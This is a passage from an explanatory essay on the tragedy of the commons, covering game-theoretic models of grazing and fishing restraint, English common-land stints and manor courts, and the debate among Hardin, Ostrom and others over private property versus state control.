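Two herders who share a meadow this year will usually share it next year. Suppose each holds back until one of them overuses, after which both overuse in every season. They value future profit less than present profit. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a dollar next season is worth 90 cents now.

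A herder who keeps holding back earns 10 every season, worth 10/(1 − δ) in all. A herder who cheats earns 11 once and 0 ever after. Holding back is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 11, or δ ≥ 1/11.

A herder would cheat only if a dollar next season were worth less than about nine cents to him today. The threat to overuse is also believable, because overusing is each herder's best reply once he expects the other to overuse.

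Restraint fails if both players know when the last season is. Nobody can punish cheating in that season, so both will cheat then. Neither therefore has a reason to hold back in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment* shows that this holds for a game of any known length. The game does not have to last forever, though, as long as another season may always follow. FAO works this out for tit for tat, the strategy of starting with restraint and then copying the other player's last move. If p is the chance of another season, b is what a player gains from the other's restraint and c is what the player loses by their own, tit for tat is a best reply to itself when p is greater than c/b. Ostrom's payoffs correspond to a gain of 11 and a loss of 1, which gives 1/11 again.

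Restraint is possible even in a game with a known end if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat. The first player then gains by trying restraint, and the other gains by acting like a tit-for-tat player. If the game is long enough, both hold back until near the end. But if the suspicion is instead that the other holds back no matter what, the best response is to exploit that player, and restraint breaks down.

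Tit for tat copes badly with accidents. If a few of one herder's cows stray over the limit in a single season, the neighbour retaliates in the next, the first herder retaliates for that, and the two take turns earning 11 and −1, an average of 5 instead of 10. The neighbour would do better to overlook the lapse whenever δ is above 1/11, which is also when tit for tat is supposed to sustain restraint. Strategies that punish and then return to cooperation avoid this problem, but they are more complicated.

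With many herders and a free choice of herd size, the temptation is larger. Eight herders on the example pasture earn $40.50 each if they keep to 4.5 animals. One of them could bring 20.25 animals for a season and earn about $103, after which all eight would go back to the equilibrium and earn $16 a season. Equating the two gives a threshold of 0.72. For n herders it is

δ = (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1),

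whatever the price and the costs. The table also gives the threshold as an interest rate, the highest rate per season at which the threat still works.

| Herders | Lowest discount factor that sustains full restraint | Highest interest rate per season |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 88.9% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 3.9% |

These interest rates equal the share of the possible rent that survives when the herders play only once. Both are 4n/(n + 1)², which falls as n grows. So a large group, which has the most to gain from restraint, can sustain it only if its members are very patient.

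### Three weaknesses of the threat

Even a hundred herders who could borrow at 3% would pass this test, but repetition does not guarantee restraint, because a threat that can sustain full restraint can also sustain many other outcomes. Under what game theorists call the folk theorem, almost any outcome that gives each player at least as much as mutual overuse can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. The eight herders could settle at 36 animals, settle at 50, or overuse the pasture every year, and the theory does not predict which.

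Some of the equilibria are unfair. FAO describes a group that tolerates one cheat and retaliates only when there are two. On the example pasture, seven herders could keep 4.5 animals each while the eighth keeps 20.25 every season. The eighth earns about $103 and the others about $23 each, which is still more than the $16 each would earn if all eight stopped holding back. If their discount factor is at least 0.70, none of the seven gains by becoming the second cheat.

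Hidden use is a more serious problem. If fishermen catch less than last year, the cause may be a change in the currents or an illegal net. Farmers who find their canal low may blame a thief when the bank is leaking. According to FAO, villagers often cannot tell whether a neighbour or an outsider has been cutting their trees. People who punish whenever the resource looks depleted will sometimes punish when nobody has cheated.

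Suppose that in the two-herder game drought spoils the grass one year in ten, overuse always spoils it, neither herder can count the other's animals, and the payoffs are averages over good and bad years. If the herders respond to spoiled grass with permanent overuse, restraint will last ten seasons on average, even if neither cheats. At a discount factor of 0.9, this arrangement is worth 53 to each of them, compared with 100 if droughts never happened. If they instead overuse for one season after every bad year and then return to restraint, the arrangement is worth 92, and the threat is still enough to deter cheating. But they have to carry it out, on average, after one in ten years of restraint, even though neither has cheated.

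Harsher threats are sometimes best. FAO retells an example in which five people each decide how hard to work to prevent damage to something they share, such as a water system. They can see the damage but not one another's effort. Left to themselves, they do half the work that would be best for the group. In the best equilibrium, they all work hard until something breaks, then slack off as much as they can, and return to hard work only when something breaks again. People would understandably rather appoint a guard than rely on this arrangement.

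Changing membership weakens the threat because someone who may move away has less to lose. *Solutions to the Problem of Free Access* multiplies the discount factor by the chance that play continues. A herder with a discount factor of 0.98 and a 5% chance each year of leaving behaves as if it were 0.93, which is high enough to sustain restraint in a group of eight but not in a group of a hundred. Newcomers weaken the threat further, because the profit from restraint attracts people who were never part of any understanding. Repetition can therefore protect a pasture whose users can keep others out, but not Hardin's "pasture open to all".

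### The fish war

So far, the herders have had the same pasture every year, however heavily they grazed it. Real stocks shrink when people take too much, and users who know this have a selfish reason to leave something for next year. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied how much restraint this produces, with international disputes over fishing rights in mind.

Suppose an unfished sea holds a stock of 1. If the fishing countries leave an amount R in the water this year, next year's stock is R to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, leaving 0.25 brings the stock back to 0.5. Each country values its catch at the logarithm of its size, so 1% more fish is worth as much in a good year as in a bad one. Each country discounts the future by a factor β per year, here 0.9.

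Suppose a country leaves 1% more fish in the sea. Next year's stock is α per cent larger, and so is the country's catch if it takes a constant share. The year after, the gain is α² per cent, and so on. After discounting, the gains add up to αβ/(1 − αβ) per cent, which is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. In return, the country gives up the fish it did not catch this year. The gains and the loss balance when R is 0.82 times the country's own catch, so it takes 55% of whatever the others leave and lets 45% remain.

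A single country therefore catches 55% of the stock every year. If there are two, each takes 55% of what the other leaves, which works out at 35.5% of the stock apiece, and only 29% stays in the water. With n countries the share left is

αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ).

When α is 0.5, the stock eventually settles at a level equal to this share.

| Countries | Share of the stock they catch each year | Steady stock | Total yearly catch |
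|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The best policy for one country fishing alone is also the best joint policy for any number of countries. Ten countries that each look ahead just as carefully, but choose their catches separately, keep the fish stock at about a sixth of its level under that policy and together catch less than three-tenths as much. They overfish despite their foresight because each country knows that the others will take most of what it leaves.

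A partial agreement may not help its members. *Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries, including coalitions. If five of ten countries act as a single country and everyone decides at the same time, the coalition catches only as much as each outsider, and its five members split that catch equally. The steady stock rises from 0.08 to 0.12, but each member's yearly catch falls by half, while each outsider's rises to two and a half times its previous level.

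In Levhari and Mirman's model, countries respond only to the number of fish in the sea and never to what another country did last year. That rules out the threats that make restraint possible in a repeated game. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, allowed such threats and set out the conditions under which they can sustain the best joint policy. With the figures used here, the threat of returning to the fish war is enough. If one of two cooperating countries broke the agreement, its loss would be equivalent to giving up about 8% of its catch every year. If one of ten did so, its loss would be equivalent to giving up about half. Cave also asked which threats would survive if the countries could renegotiate. This matters because every country would be better off forgiving a breach, and a country that expects forgiveness has little to fear from breaking the agreement.

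The fish war always depletes the stock without wiping it out, but only because of the growth rule. If the countries leave a hundredth of the original stock, it grows tenfold in a year. Few real animals breed that fast, and even a sole owner may choose to exhaust a stock that grows slowly enough. The comparison between competition and cooperation is also less clear-cut when fish become more expensive to catch as the stock thins. In *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, Hartwick (1980) let boats enter or leave and found several equilibria for both competing and cooperating boats. He concluded that competition need not mean more boats and fewer fish.

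### When overuse changes the game

Evolutionary game theory does not require players to calculate far ahead. They follow simple habits, and the more profitable habits spread, because people copy success or because successful animals have more young. Faysse describes a model of this kind in which some players care about their partner's profit. That concern survives if the partners' efforts benefit each other. If their efforts harm each other, as extra cattle do, only selfishness survives. The conscientious herder faces the same problem, because his neighbours profit most from his restraint.

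In newer models, the habits change the resource and the resource changes the payoffs. Weitz, Eksin, Paarporn and colleagues (2016), in *An Oscillating Tragedy of the Commons in Replicator Dynamics with Game-Environment Feedback*, studied a population in which overuse brings the higher payoff while the resource is plentiful and restraint does once it is scarce. Overusers spread until they deplete the resource, then restraint spreads, the resource recovers, and overuse regains its advantage. This cycle may continue indefinitely. To avert the tragedy, restraint must bring the higher payoff in the depleted state even for someone surrounded by overusers, as it does in chicken.

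Hilbe, Šimsa, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Stochastic Games*, let the players' choices decide which game they play next. Cooperation can then spread even if it would fail in each game played on its own. A version of Ostrom's meadow with two games, both prisoner's dilemmas, shows why. When the grass is good, the payoffs are the usual 10, 11, −1 and 0. When it is poor, mutual restraint earns 2 and lone overuse 3, and the other two payoffs stay the same. The grass is good after a season in which both players held back and poor after any other.

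If the neighbour always holds back and never retaliates, a herder who overuses once gains 1 this season but earns 2 instead of 10 in the next, because the grass is poor. Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever the discount factor is above 1/8. If the neighbour always overuses, the grass is always poor and the best reply is to overuse as well. The state of the grass links two prisoner's dilemmas into an assurance game, and here the preference for joint restraint does come from the pasture.

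The result depends on one herder's animals being able to spoil the whole meadow in a season, so that the offender loses far more than he gains. That is plausible for two families on a small meadow, or for a crew fishing with dynamite. When a hundred herders share a plain and no single herder affects the grass much, an offender loses very little by overgrazing, and the herders again need some way of watching one another.

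## Open access and common property

Hardin's pasture is "open to all", and newcomers compete away the last of the profit and weaken the threat of retaliation. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who may graze a shared pasture and who decides how many animals they bring.

### One pasture, four regimes

Feeny, Berkes, McCay and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, sort the ways of holding a common-pool resource into four. One is open access, with no limit on who comes or what they take. Common property belongs to an identifiable group whose members keep outsiders away and regulate their own use. Private property gives one person or company the right to exclude everybody else and to decide on the use of the resource. State property leaves these decisions to a government. (Their own labels differ a little: they write "communal property" for the group's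 regime and "common property" for the type of resource.)

The example pasture could be under any of them.

| Regime | Who may graze | Who sets the number of animals | Herd | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open access** | Anyone | Nobody | 72 | $0 |
| **Common property, no limit on members** | Eight families | Each family for itself | 64 | $128 |
| **Common property, agreed limit** | Eight families | The families together | 36 | $324 |
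| **Private property** | The owner, and anyone the owner admits | The owner | 36 | $324 |
| **State property** | Whoever the government admits | Officials | 36 at best | Up to $324 |

The figures leave out the cost of fences, meetings and officials, and are calculated as if whoever sets the limit knows the best one. Keeping strangers out raises the rent from nothing to $128. The other $196 depends on a limit that binds the eight families, and a group may well keep strangers out without limiting its own members.

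The legal property regime may differ from the one that operates in practice. Alarmed by deforestation, Nepal's government nationalised the country's forests in 1957, including many that villages had held in common. Feeny and colleagues report that the result was closer to open access. Villagers who no longer controlled the nearby forest often cut what they could, and deforestation sped up. In 1976 the government began experimenting with restoring communal rights.

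### "Everybody's property"

The agricultural economists S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop had raised the objection fifteen years earlier. In *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (1975), they argued that common property had never been everybody's property, so the economists' saying that "everybody's property is nobody's property" did not apply to it. In Roman law, English common law and German land law, common property meant that a number of owners had equal rights to use something, though they might use very different amounts. Owners kept their rights even if they did not use them, and people outside the group had no right at all. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued that property that excludes no one is a contradiction in terms, so economists should not have called high-seas fisheries common property when nobody owned them.

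Hardin could have accepted this correction and kept his argument by changing a word in his title, but the word affects what people take the cause to be. Users have to stop sharing if sharing itself does the damage, but if the cause is the lack of any limit, they can adopt one and go on sharing. Karpoff makes a similar complaint from the side of the property-rights economists. They had traced the problem to non-exclusive rights of use before Hardin wrote, whereas Hardin traced it to free choice in a world of limited carrying capacity.

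Feeny and colleagues agree with Hardin that open access leads to overuse. Whalers depleted one stock after another in the open ocean, and hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon and very nearly the bison. But Feeny and colleagues add that open access was often fairly new. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, on Pacific islands and on the salmon rivers of north-western North America, colonial rule had broken up earlier systems that controlled who could use the land or water. At least twice since the nineteenth century, indigenous communities' control of their hunting and fishing lands around James Bay in Canada collapsed when outsiders moved in and recovered when the communities could exclude them again. The land and the animals were the same throughout, so this is better evidence of the effect of exclusion than a comparison between different places.

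One weakness of the objection is that Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop's definition guarantees only that some people are excluded. Eight families who kept others out but set no limit on their own animals would still put 64 on the example pasture. Whether members also restrain one another is an empirical question. Feeny and colleagues count a resource as a success if its users have sustained it for future generations, but they say its use need not have been optimal, so a pasture could pass their test and still be overused.

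### Who could graze an English common

Lloyd's pastures were in England, though Hardin did not say where his was. English common land belonged to one person, often the lord of the manor, but several others had a right to use it. It included rough grazing (known as the waste), arable fields after the harvest, and meadows after the hay was in. Leigh Shaw-Taylor, a historian at Cambridge, thinks about half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, used land belonging to charities as a sample and got lower figures, perhaps a third in 1500 and 27% in 1600.

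In *Who had access to common land?* (2025), Shaw-Taylor explains that the right to graze animals came with land in the common fields or with particular houses. In Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire, 53 houses carried such rights in 1798, each for two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64% of the men in the village but only 13–18% of the tenants of these houses, and they owned almost none of them. Farmers rented 69% of the houses, and some had as many as five. From this and similar villages, Shaw-Taylor concludes that by the end of the eighteenth century 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land.

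Labourers may have had more access in earlier centuries, though Shaw-Taylor knows of no positive evidence for it. Healey's *Co-operation and conflict* (2015) studies the English commons between 1500 and 1700. He thinks that most people in places that still had commons could use them in some way. Many of these uses, such as cutting peat, gathering firewood or collecting leftover grain after the harvest, did not involve cattle. He accepts that the valuable grazing rights may have been quite restricted. The closest England came to a pasture open to all was probably the waste open to the landless poor, which Clark and Clark estimate covered only 4% of the land in 1600, most of it low in quality.

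### Stints and the manor court

Medieval villages often limited grazing by a rule called levancy and couchancy. Commoners could put out only as many animals in summer as they could feed in winter from their own holdings. The rule was easy to apply, especially if the village also stopped people from bringing in hay. But it tied the size of the herd to the supply of winter feed, whatever the state of the common, so farmers who learned to grow more feed could keep more animals on the same grass.

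Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop write that where overgrazing threatened, villages limited each user to a fixed number of animals, such as one horse, two cows, ten pigs and six geese. The English called this limit a stint. The holder of a cottage with common rights could typically keep two cows and a few sheep, while farmers' stints rose with their land, perhaps one cow for every 30 acres.

Healey describes a 1591 survey of 29 southern manors of the Duchy of Lancaster. Twenty-one relied entirely on stints, and three more stinted their sheep but not their cattle. Five reported no limit at all, and all five were in forest country, where the commons were larger and there was less need to count. Elsewhere, tenants who claimed the right to graze "without number" often meant that they followed the winter-feed rule.

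A stint needs enforcing, since each family still gains by slipping in an extra animal. In England, the manor court enforced it. The court appointed officers from among the tenants, usually for a year, and a jury of tenants heard the cases and set the fines. Nettleton in Wiltshire had two "sheeptellers" to count the sheep. Castlerigg and Derwentwater in Cumberland appointed 22 officers in a year, including two to look after pigs, and had 14 jurors. Iwerne Minster in Dorset fined people three shillings and fourpence in 1565 for putting pigs on the common before the harvest.

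The officers sometimes met resistance. In 1621 William Harding of Broughton Gifford refused to account for his sheep, and the overseers had to use force to drive them to the pound. In Westmorland in 1576, a man driving a neighbour's sheep off a disputed hillside was beaten with a piked stave.

The courts also spent much of their time deciding who could not use the common. In 1670 the court at Bausley, on the Welsh border, ruled that inhabitants without common rights must keep their animals off the land. In 1542 Great Horwood limited cottagers to two cattle, a mare and a calf. The jurors were usually established tenants, perhaps disproportionately the larger landholders, and Healey suspects that over time many villages "stinted out" their cottagers. So the rules may have favoured larger farmers over smaller ones as well as protecting the grass.

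### Did the rules prevent overgrazing?

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop deny that overgrazing was a cause of enclosure, the process that turned common land into private fields. Buck (1985), in *No Tragedy on the Commons*, also defends the English system, saying it "succeeded in its time", but attributes its decline partly to widespread abuse of the rules, along with land reforms and the industrial revolution. Healey says nobody can be certain how well the regulation worked. He thinks the long survival of many commons suggests that it could succeed, but that failures of management may have helped lead to enclosure.

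The survival of village commons shows that villagers did not ruin them, but not that they avoided overuse. An overused commons, with thin cattle like those Lloyd described, can also last.

A stint does not prove much either. On the example pasture, a stint of eight animals per family would change nothing. In *Stints and sustainability* (2010), Winchester and Straughton find that pressure on grazing was only one reason stints spread. Some stints in the northern uplands grew out of arrangements for grazing animals in private forests.

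The profit from enclosing common fields may be a better guide to how well they worked than how long they survived. According to some accounts, common fields cost their owners 15% of their potential income for generations, and historians have offered ingenious explanations of why owners put up with this. Clark's *Commons Sense* (1998) gives a simpler explanation, that enclosing the fields generally did not pay before 1750. Then prices changed, private rights became slightly more efficient, and people responded quickly.

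If grazing had been as wasteful as it is on the example pasture without a limit, where the herders lose three-fifths of the possible rent, owners would have had a strong reason to enclose much earlier. The comparison is rough because Clark wrote about common fields, where people grew their own crops and shared only the grazing after the harvest and in fallow years. The result may not hold for land grazed in common all year, but it makes a large, lasting loss from sharing hard to believe for much of English farming.

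### Hardin's missing adjective

Thirty years after the essay, Hardin conceded part of his critics' case. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he wrote that, judging by their criticism, his weightiest mistake had been "the omission of the modifying adjective 'unmanaged'". He and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people felt free to help themselves. In his Econlib entry he had already accepted that stinting saved some English pastures from ruin, and had called these "managed commons".

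Adding the word "unmanaged" does not weaken the pasture model, because that pasture was open to all from the start. But it excludes some of the cases to which Hardin had applied the model. Appell (1993), in *Hardin's Myth of the Commons*, points out that these included the leasing of grazing rights in national forests. The federal government decides who holds those rights. According to Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, its agencies allot grazing permits by the forage available and the winter feed on the rancher's own land, much as an English village did. In the 1968 essay, Hardin complained that ranchers kept pressing officials to let in more animals. If the officials gave in and the range was damaged, the cause was bad management, which "unmanaged" does not cover.

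In 1977 Hardin also defined the idea of the commons as the belief that what many people own should be "free for the taking of anyone who feels a need for it". Appell answers that a corporation has many owners, and nobody thinks its property is free for the taking. By 1998 Hardin had rightly dropped this general claim about shared ownership.

Hardin still claimed that there are only two remedies. A managed commons, he wrote, "describes either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise", and either may work or fail. The English common fits neither well. The lord owned the soil, families owned the cattle, and a jury of tenants enforced the limits. In the Econlib entry, he called stinting "the logical equivalent of socialism". If any rule that a group makes for itself counts as socialism, his two remedies cover every case, but only because he uses the word so broadly. The claim that there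 are only two remedies is then no reason to prefer a government department to a village jury.

Hardin came close to saying as much himself. His Econlib entry describes the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose members share their goods, and says that shame is enough to manage the sharing in colonies of fewer than about 150 people. His 1968 phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" would describe a manor court well, though Feeny and colleagues think he probably meant laws passed by a representative government.

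Hardin also kept his claim that in an unmanaged commons "ruin is inevitable". But lack of management alone doesn't make ruin inevitable, because whether the grass survives open access also depends on, among other things, how fast it grows back. The Econlib entry allows an exception when there is no scarcity, as when early American colonists hunted game that replaced itself as fast as they killed it. The 1968 argument survives only as the claim that people who can take freely from a scarce resource will usually overuse it. It no longer establishes whether the users of a particular shared resource can take freely.

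### The rules on an open pasture

*Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture* (Cole, Epstein and McGinnis, 2014) argues that Hardin's open pasture must have some rules, because a pasture without any would never be overgrazed. Both Hardin and his critics describe it as having none, and Ostrom left the box for rules and governance empty when she drew a diagram of it in 2007.

Nobody owns Hardin's pasture, but each herder owns his cattle, even when they wander off to graze. The grass belongs to nobody until a cow eats it, and then it belongs to the cow's owner as part of the cow. Lawyers call this the rule of capture. The herder can also sell the cow, and somebody will enforce the sale. The gain of nearly +1 that Hardin assigns to a herder who adds an animal depends on all of this.

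The rule of capture has done similar damage on private land. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied it to oil, so landowners had no claim to the oil beneath their land until they pumped it out. Feeny and colleagues describe how neighbours over the same pool raced to drain it. They drilled more wells than they needed and recovered less oil overall, although each owned their land outright.

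Cole and colleagues then change the rules on the pasture one at a time. Suppose the law let anyone catch and keep a cow on the pasture, as if it were a wild animal. Few herders would let their cows out, and the pasture would be underused. This would prevent overgrazing, but an empty pasture earns nothing, the same as one with 72 animals on it.

The grass could also remain common property after a cow had eaten it, giving every herder a claim to part of the cow's price. Cole and colleagues say that this could curb overgrazing as effectively as privatising the land would, though measuring each share would be difficult. If the eight herders split every sale equally but each paid for his own animals, the first animal on the example pasture would bring its keeper $2.84 and cost him $5, so nobody would keep any. If they also pooled the costs, each would receive an eighth of the total rent, so the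 herd that was best for the group would be best for every member.

Some fishermen in New Jersey had a marketing cooperative that set the total catch and shared out the revenue regardless of what each boat brought in, which reduced the incentive to overfish. They wanted to keep prices up on the New York market, and Feeny and colleagues think any benefit to the fish may have been a side effect.

Without a market, herders would keep cattle only for their own use. If each of the eight families could use four animals, there would be 32 on the pasture, fewer than the best number. Cole and colleagues admit that this limit would fail if there were too many people. Twenty such families would bring 80 animals, more than open access does with a market. Population growth, which was Hardin's real worry, could therefore wear out the pasture even without a market.

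Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop provide some evidence that markets can contribute to overuse. Hunting and gathering societies had often lived within their resources for long periods through customs such as sharing, closed seasons and splitting groups that grew too large. Many began to overuse their resources when they could trade for outside goods, or when a government demanded taxes in cash. But the Alpine meadows stayed in common use through centuries of trade, so markets need not lead to overuse if users have effective limits.

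None of this contradicts Hardin's account of the herder's incentives, and Cole and colleagues do not recommend abolishing private cattle. They add that a rule for the pasture has to work alongside the other rules already in force. They give the example of water, which cattle need as well as grass. Hardin did not mention a well, but a village that controlled the only one could limit the herd without fencing the pasture.

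The same thing happened over time with the English stints. Once a village had fixed the number of animals that went with each holding, Winchester and Straughton write, holders could then transfer the grazing right separately from the land. The grazing could pass to whoever could pay for it, even if the limit on the herd did not change.

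## Private property or state control: the choice said to follow from Hardin

Hardin's claim that there are only two remedies for an overused commons was already familiar when he repeated it in 1998. By the early 1980s, many writers on forests, fisheries and grazing land held that a shared resource needs either private owners or a government in charge, and many of them cited Hardin. Set out in steps, the argument is:

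1. If nobody limits the use of a shared resource, the users will ruin it.
2. The users cannot limit it themselves.
3. Only private owners or the state can limit it for them.
4. So somebody has to impose private ownership or state control.

Even without ruin, heavy overuse would be reason enough to act if the remedy cost less than the overuse. On the example pasture, eight herders with no limit earn $128 a season out of a possible $324. An owner or agency that fixed this for $100 would leave the herders with $224, but one that cost $250 would leave them with $74, less than they had before. Ostrom observed that advocates of central control gave this cost little thought.

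The pasture model shows that users will not limit themselves one at a time, because no herder gains by cutting back alone. It does not show that the herders would reject a rule that binds all of them. Each earns $40.50 with an enforced limit and $16 without one, so all eight would vote for the limit as long as enforcement cost each of them less than $24.50. A herder can sensibly vote for a rule that he would break if nobody enforced it. The argument for private property or state control therefore also depends on the users having no way to meet, agree on a limit and enforce it. This is often true of trawlers from a dozen countries but seldom of a village.

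Hardin's remarks on English stints revealed a weakness in the claim that only owners and states can limit use. The claim covers every case only if a jury of villagers counts as an owner or a state. Even if the claim were right, the word "impose" would need a separate defence, because the herders might ask for the fences or the warden themselves.

### Who wanted the state, and who wanted owners

Some readers of Hardin concluded that only a powerful government could save the environment, and Ostrom collected their statements. The political scientist William Ophuls wrote in 1973 that people would escape the tragedy of the commons only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan". Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a ruler strong enough to keep the peace among people who would otherwise fight. A year later, the economist Robert Heilbroner wrote that controlling ecological problems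 might take "iron governments", perhaps military ones.

Others asked for less. The biologist David Ehrenfeld, citing Hardin, argued in 1972 that nobody acting in their own interest has a reason to spare a public resource, so public agencies, governments or international bodies must regulate its use. He admitted that this was simple in theory but difficult in practice. Ian Carruthers and Roy Stoner argued in a 1981 World Bank paper on groundwater that common property resources need public control if their development is to be economically efficient. Their claim is about waste, and could be true even of a resource that was in no danger of being destroyed.

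Advocates of private ownership also drew on Hardin's essay. In *Resolving the Tragedy of the Commons by Creating Private Property Rights* (1981), Smith concluded from Hardin's analysis and the economics of common property that private rights were "the only way" to save wildlife. Welch (1983) called full property rights necessary to prevent overgrazing. According to Ostrom, Welch's main worry was how to impose private ownership on people who did not want to give up the commons they used.

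Smith, an economic consultant, asked why Atwater's prairie chicken was in danger of extinction but the Rhode Island Red was not, and why hunters had nearly wiped out the American buffalo while the Hereford cow thrived. He answered that farmers own their chickens and cattle, whereas American law treats native wildlife as the property of the people, even on private land. About 75 million buffalo once roamed the western plains. By 1895 little more than 800 were left, most in captivity or on private ranches.

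Smith's most detailed case was the green turtle. The Caribbean may have held 50 million of them before Europeans arrived, and by 1981 it had no more than a few thousand. A company in the Cayman Islands had learned to breed them in captivity, but the United States banned imports of farmed turtle products along with wild ones. Smith blamed the ban for the smuggling that followed, and pointed to two seized shipments containing meat from nearly nine thousand wild olive ridleys, another species of turtle.

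These comparisons show that an owner who can keep others out has a reason to look after a herd. They are weaker evidence that only private ownership can provide that reason. Smith put "public, communal, or common property" into a single category, six years after Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had distinguished common property from open access, and most of the failures he cited involved animals that almost anyone could take. He also noted exceptions in some European countries, where landowners own the wildlife or share its management with the state, and where there were fewer problems of overexploitation.

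The salmon business he admired was also a mixture. The timber company Weyerhaeuser planned to raise young salmon in ponds in Oregon and release them into a bay, from which they would swim out to sea. The fish would belong to the company in the ponds and to whoever caught them in the sea. Weyerhaeuser could not stop fishermen from catching the returning adults at the mouth of the bay, but it expected a profit if one in a hundred came back to its fish ladders.

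Smith also rejected Hardin's two-way choice as "insufficient", because he regarded state ownership as little more than a commons with extra regulations. The two camps agreed on the problem, but each thought one of Hardin's two solutions was wrong.

### What Hardin recommended

Hardin's recommendations changed with the resource he was discussing, and later they became more rigid.

| When | Subject | Remedies Hardin named |
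|---|---|---|
| **1968** | Food and pasture | Private property, "or something formally like it" |
| **1968** | Pollution | Coercive laws or taxes |
| **1968** | National parks | Sale, or public ownership with entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue |
| **1968** | Births | Coercion agreed by most of the people affected |
| **1972** | Oceans | "Free enterprise and socialism" as the only two possibilities |
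| **1978** | Shared resources in general | Private enterprise or socialism |

Readers have disagreed about whether Hardin favoured private property or state control. Karpoff finds that Hardin emphasised coercive policies, including conventional environmental regulation, whereas earlier property-rights economists had found less coercive solutions. According to Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons*, the historian Joachim Radkau also thought Hardin wanted more government or international control. Locher says that French readers often wrongly suppose that Hardin offered only the market as a solution. Smith called Hardin "somewhat ambiguous" and thought he leaned towards private property when he discussed the parks. Hardin's list of options for the parks is poor evidence for that, since four of the five keep them in public hands.

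Locher thinks that Hardin set out a choice between property rights and centralised administration. A good deal supports this reading. Hardin ruled out appeals to conscience, so any remedy had to involve compulsion, and he never described the users of a resource making their own rules. As early as 1969, the political scientist Beryl Crowe criticised him in *Science* for trusting administrators too much.

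But Hardin never says in the 1968 essay that there are only two possibilities. A tax on pollution leaves the factory in private hands and lets its owner decide how much to discharge. His example of acceptable coercion was the parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like if they pay for it. When he summed up how people had given up the commons in food, he mentioned "restricting pastures" alongside the enclosure of farmland. Feeny and colleagues are probably right that he had national laws in mind when he wrote that the people affected may agree by majority to coerce one another, but the rule as he wrote it could also apply to a village.

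The strict choice dates from 1972, when Hardin was writing about the oceans. He doubted that anybody could fence the sea, so he wanted an international agency to issue and enforce "directives". In the 1978 essay, which is harsher, he argued that people in a crowded world must answer to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches", and that change would have to come with whatever force was needed to make it last.

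Ostrom quoted these words beside a sentence from Hardin's 1968 essay, in which he called the commons "too horrifying to contemplate". The pairing makes the 1968 essay sound more authoritarian than it was, because the sentence came from a defence of private property and inheritance, which Hardin thought unjust but better than ruin.

He also favoured different solutions in different cases. Locher found that Hardin's 1950 biology textbook praised the federal campaign against soil erosion and argued that forests needed public management because companies looked only to the short term. To limit births, he came to favour a market in the United States, where couples would buy and sell permits to have children, and authoritarian state policies in countries such as India and China. Even the permit market would have relied on the state to issue permits and punish people who had children without one.

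Hardin's later Econlib entry was more favorable to private ownership. He wanted governments to allow ownership of the fish in a given area, and argued that limits on fishing days or on the total catch led to a race that wasted money on boats. He also thought that private owners of roads would relieve congestion by charging tolls. The entry opens with satellite pictures from 1974, which showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in the devastated grazing land of northern Africa. Investigators found that the patch was fenced land with plenty of grass. Its owners had split it into five parts and moved their animals to a new one each year, giving every part four years to recover.

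Hardin attributed the difference to ownership, since the land outside the fence was open to any nomad's herd. The pictures support him on open access, but they cannot show how well herders would have done if they had kept strangers out and rotated their grazing as a group, because neither side of the fence was common property.

### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom first criticized each side for calling its own solution "the only way" to prevent the tragedy. If either private property or state control is the only way, the other cannot work. "Contradictory positions cannot both be right," she wrote, and she thought both were too sweeping.

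This argument shows that Ophuls and Welch cannot both be right, but not which of them is wrong. It doesn't refute Hardin, because he can say without contradiction that a commons needs one remedy or the other. To refute him, Ostrom needed a commons that worked with neither private property nor state control. She offered the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers take turns at named fishing spots and police the rotation themselves. She did not conclude that users always manage this, and she wanted to know why some groups escape the trap and others do not.

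Ostrom also noticed that both camps gave the state the decisive role. One wanted a central authority to keep making decisions about a resource, and the other wanted the state to assign ownership rights and then step back. Either way, outsiders would impose the change on the users. Officials would have to know the resource well enough to design the right arrangement and introduce it at low cost. Ostrom thought getting institutions right was slow, contentious work that depended on local knowledge.

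Ostrom also argued that working institutions are rarely purely private or purely public. A market is itself a public good, because it is open to traders who contributed nothing to setting it up, and it can't last long without public institutions to support it. At Alanya, the fishers did most of the work themselves, but a national law gave fishing cooperatives a say over local arrangements, and the mayor and local police received the signed list of fishing spots every year.

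If the categories were never meant to be pure, as a defender of the two-way choice could argue, then Alanya is state control with some of the work delegated, and the advice to choose state control covers both a ministry that sets every catch and a ministry that files a list. Ostrom complained that the prescriptions were empty in this way. Saying that central regulation is necessary leaves open how to choose the regulators, where they will get their information, and who will check their work. Calling for private rights leaves open how to define them, who pays to keep other people away, and who settles disputes. It also doesn't specify whether to divide a resource among its users or to give one company the sole right to harvest all of it.

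### Models as metaphors

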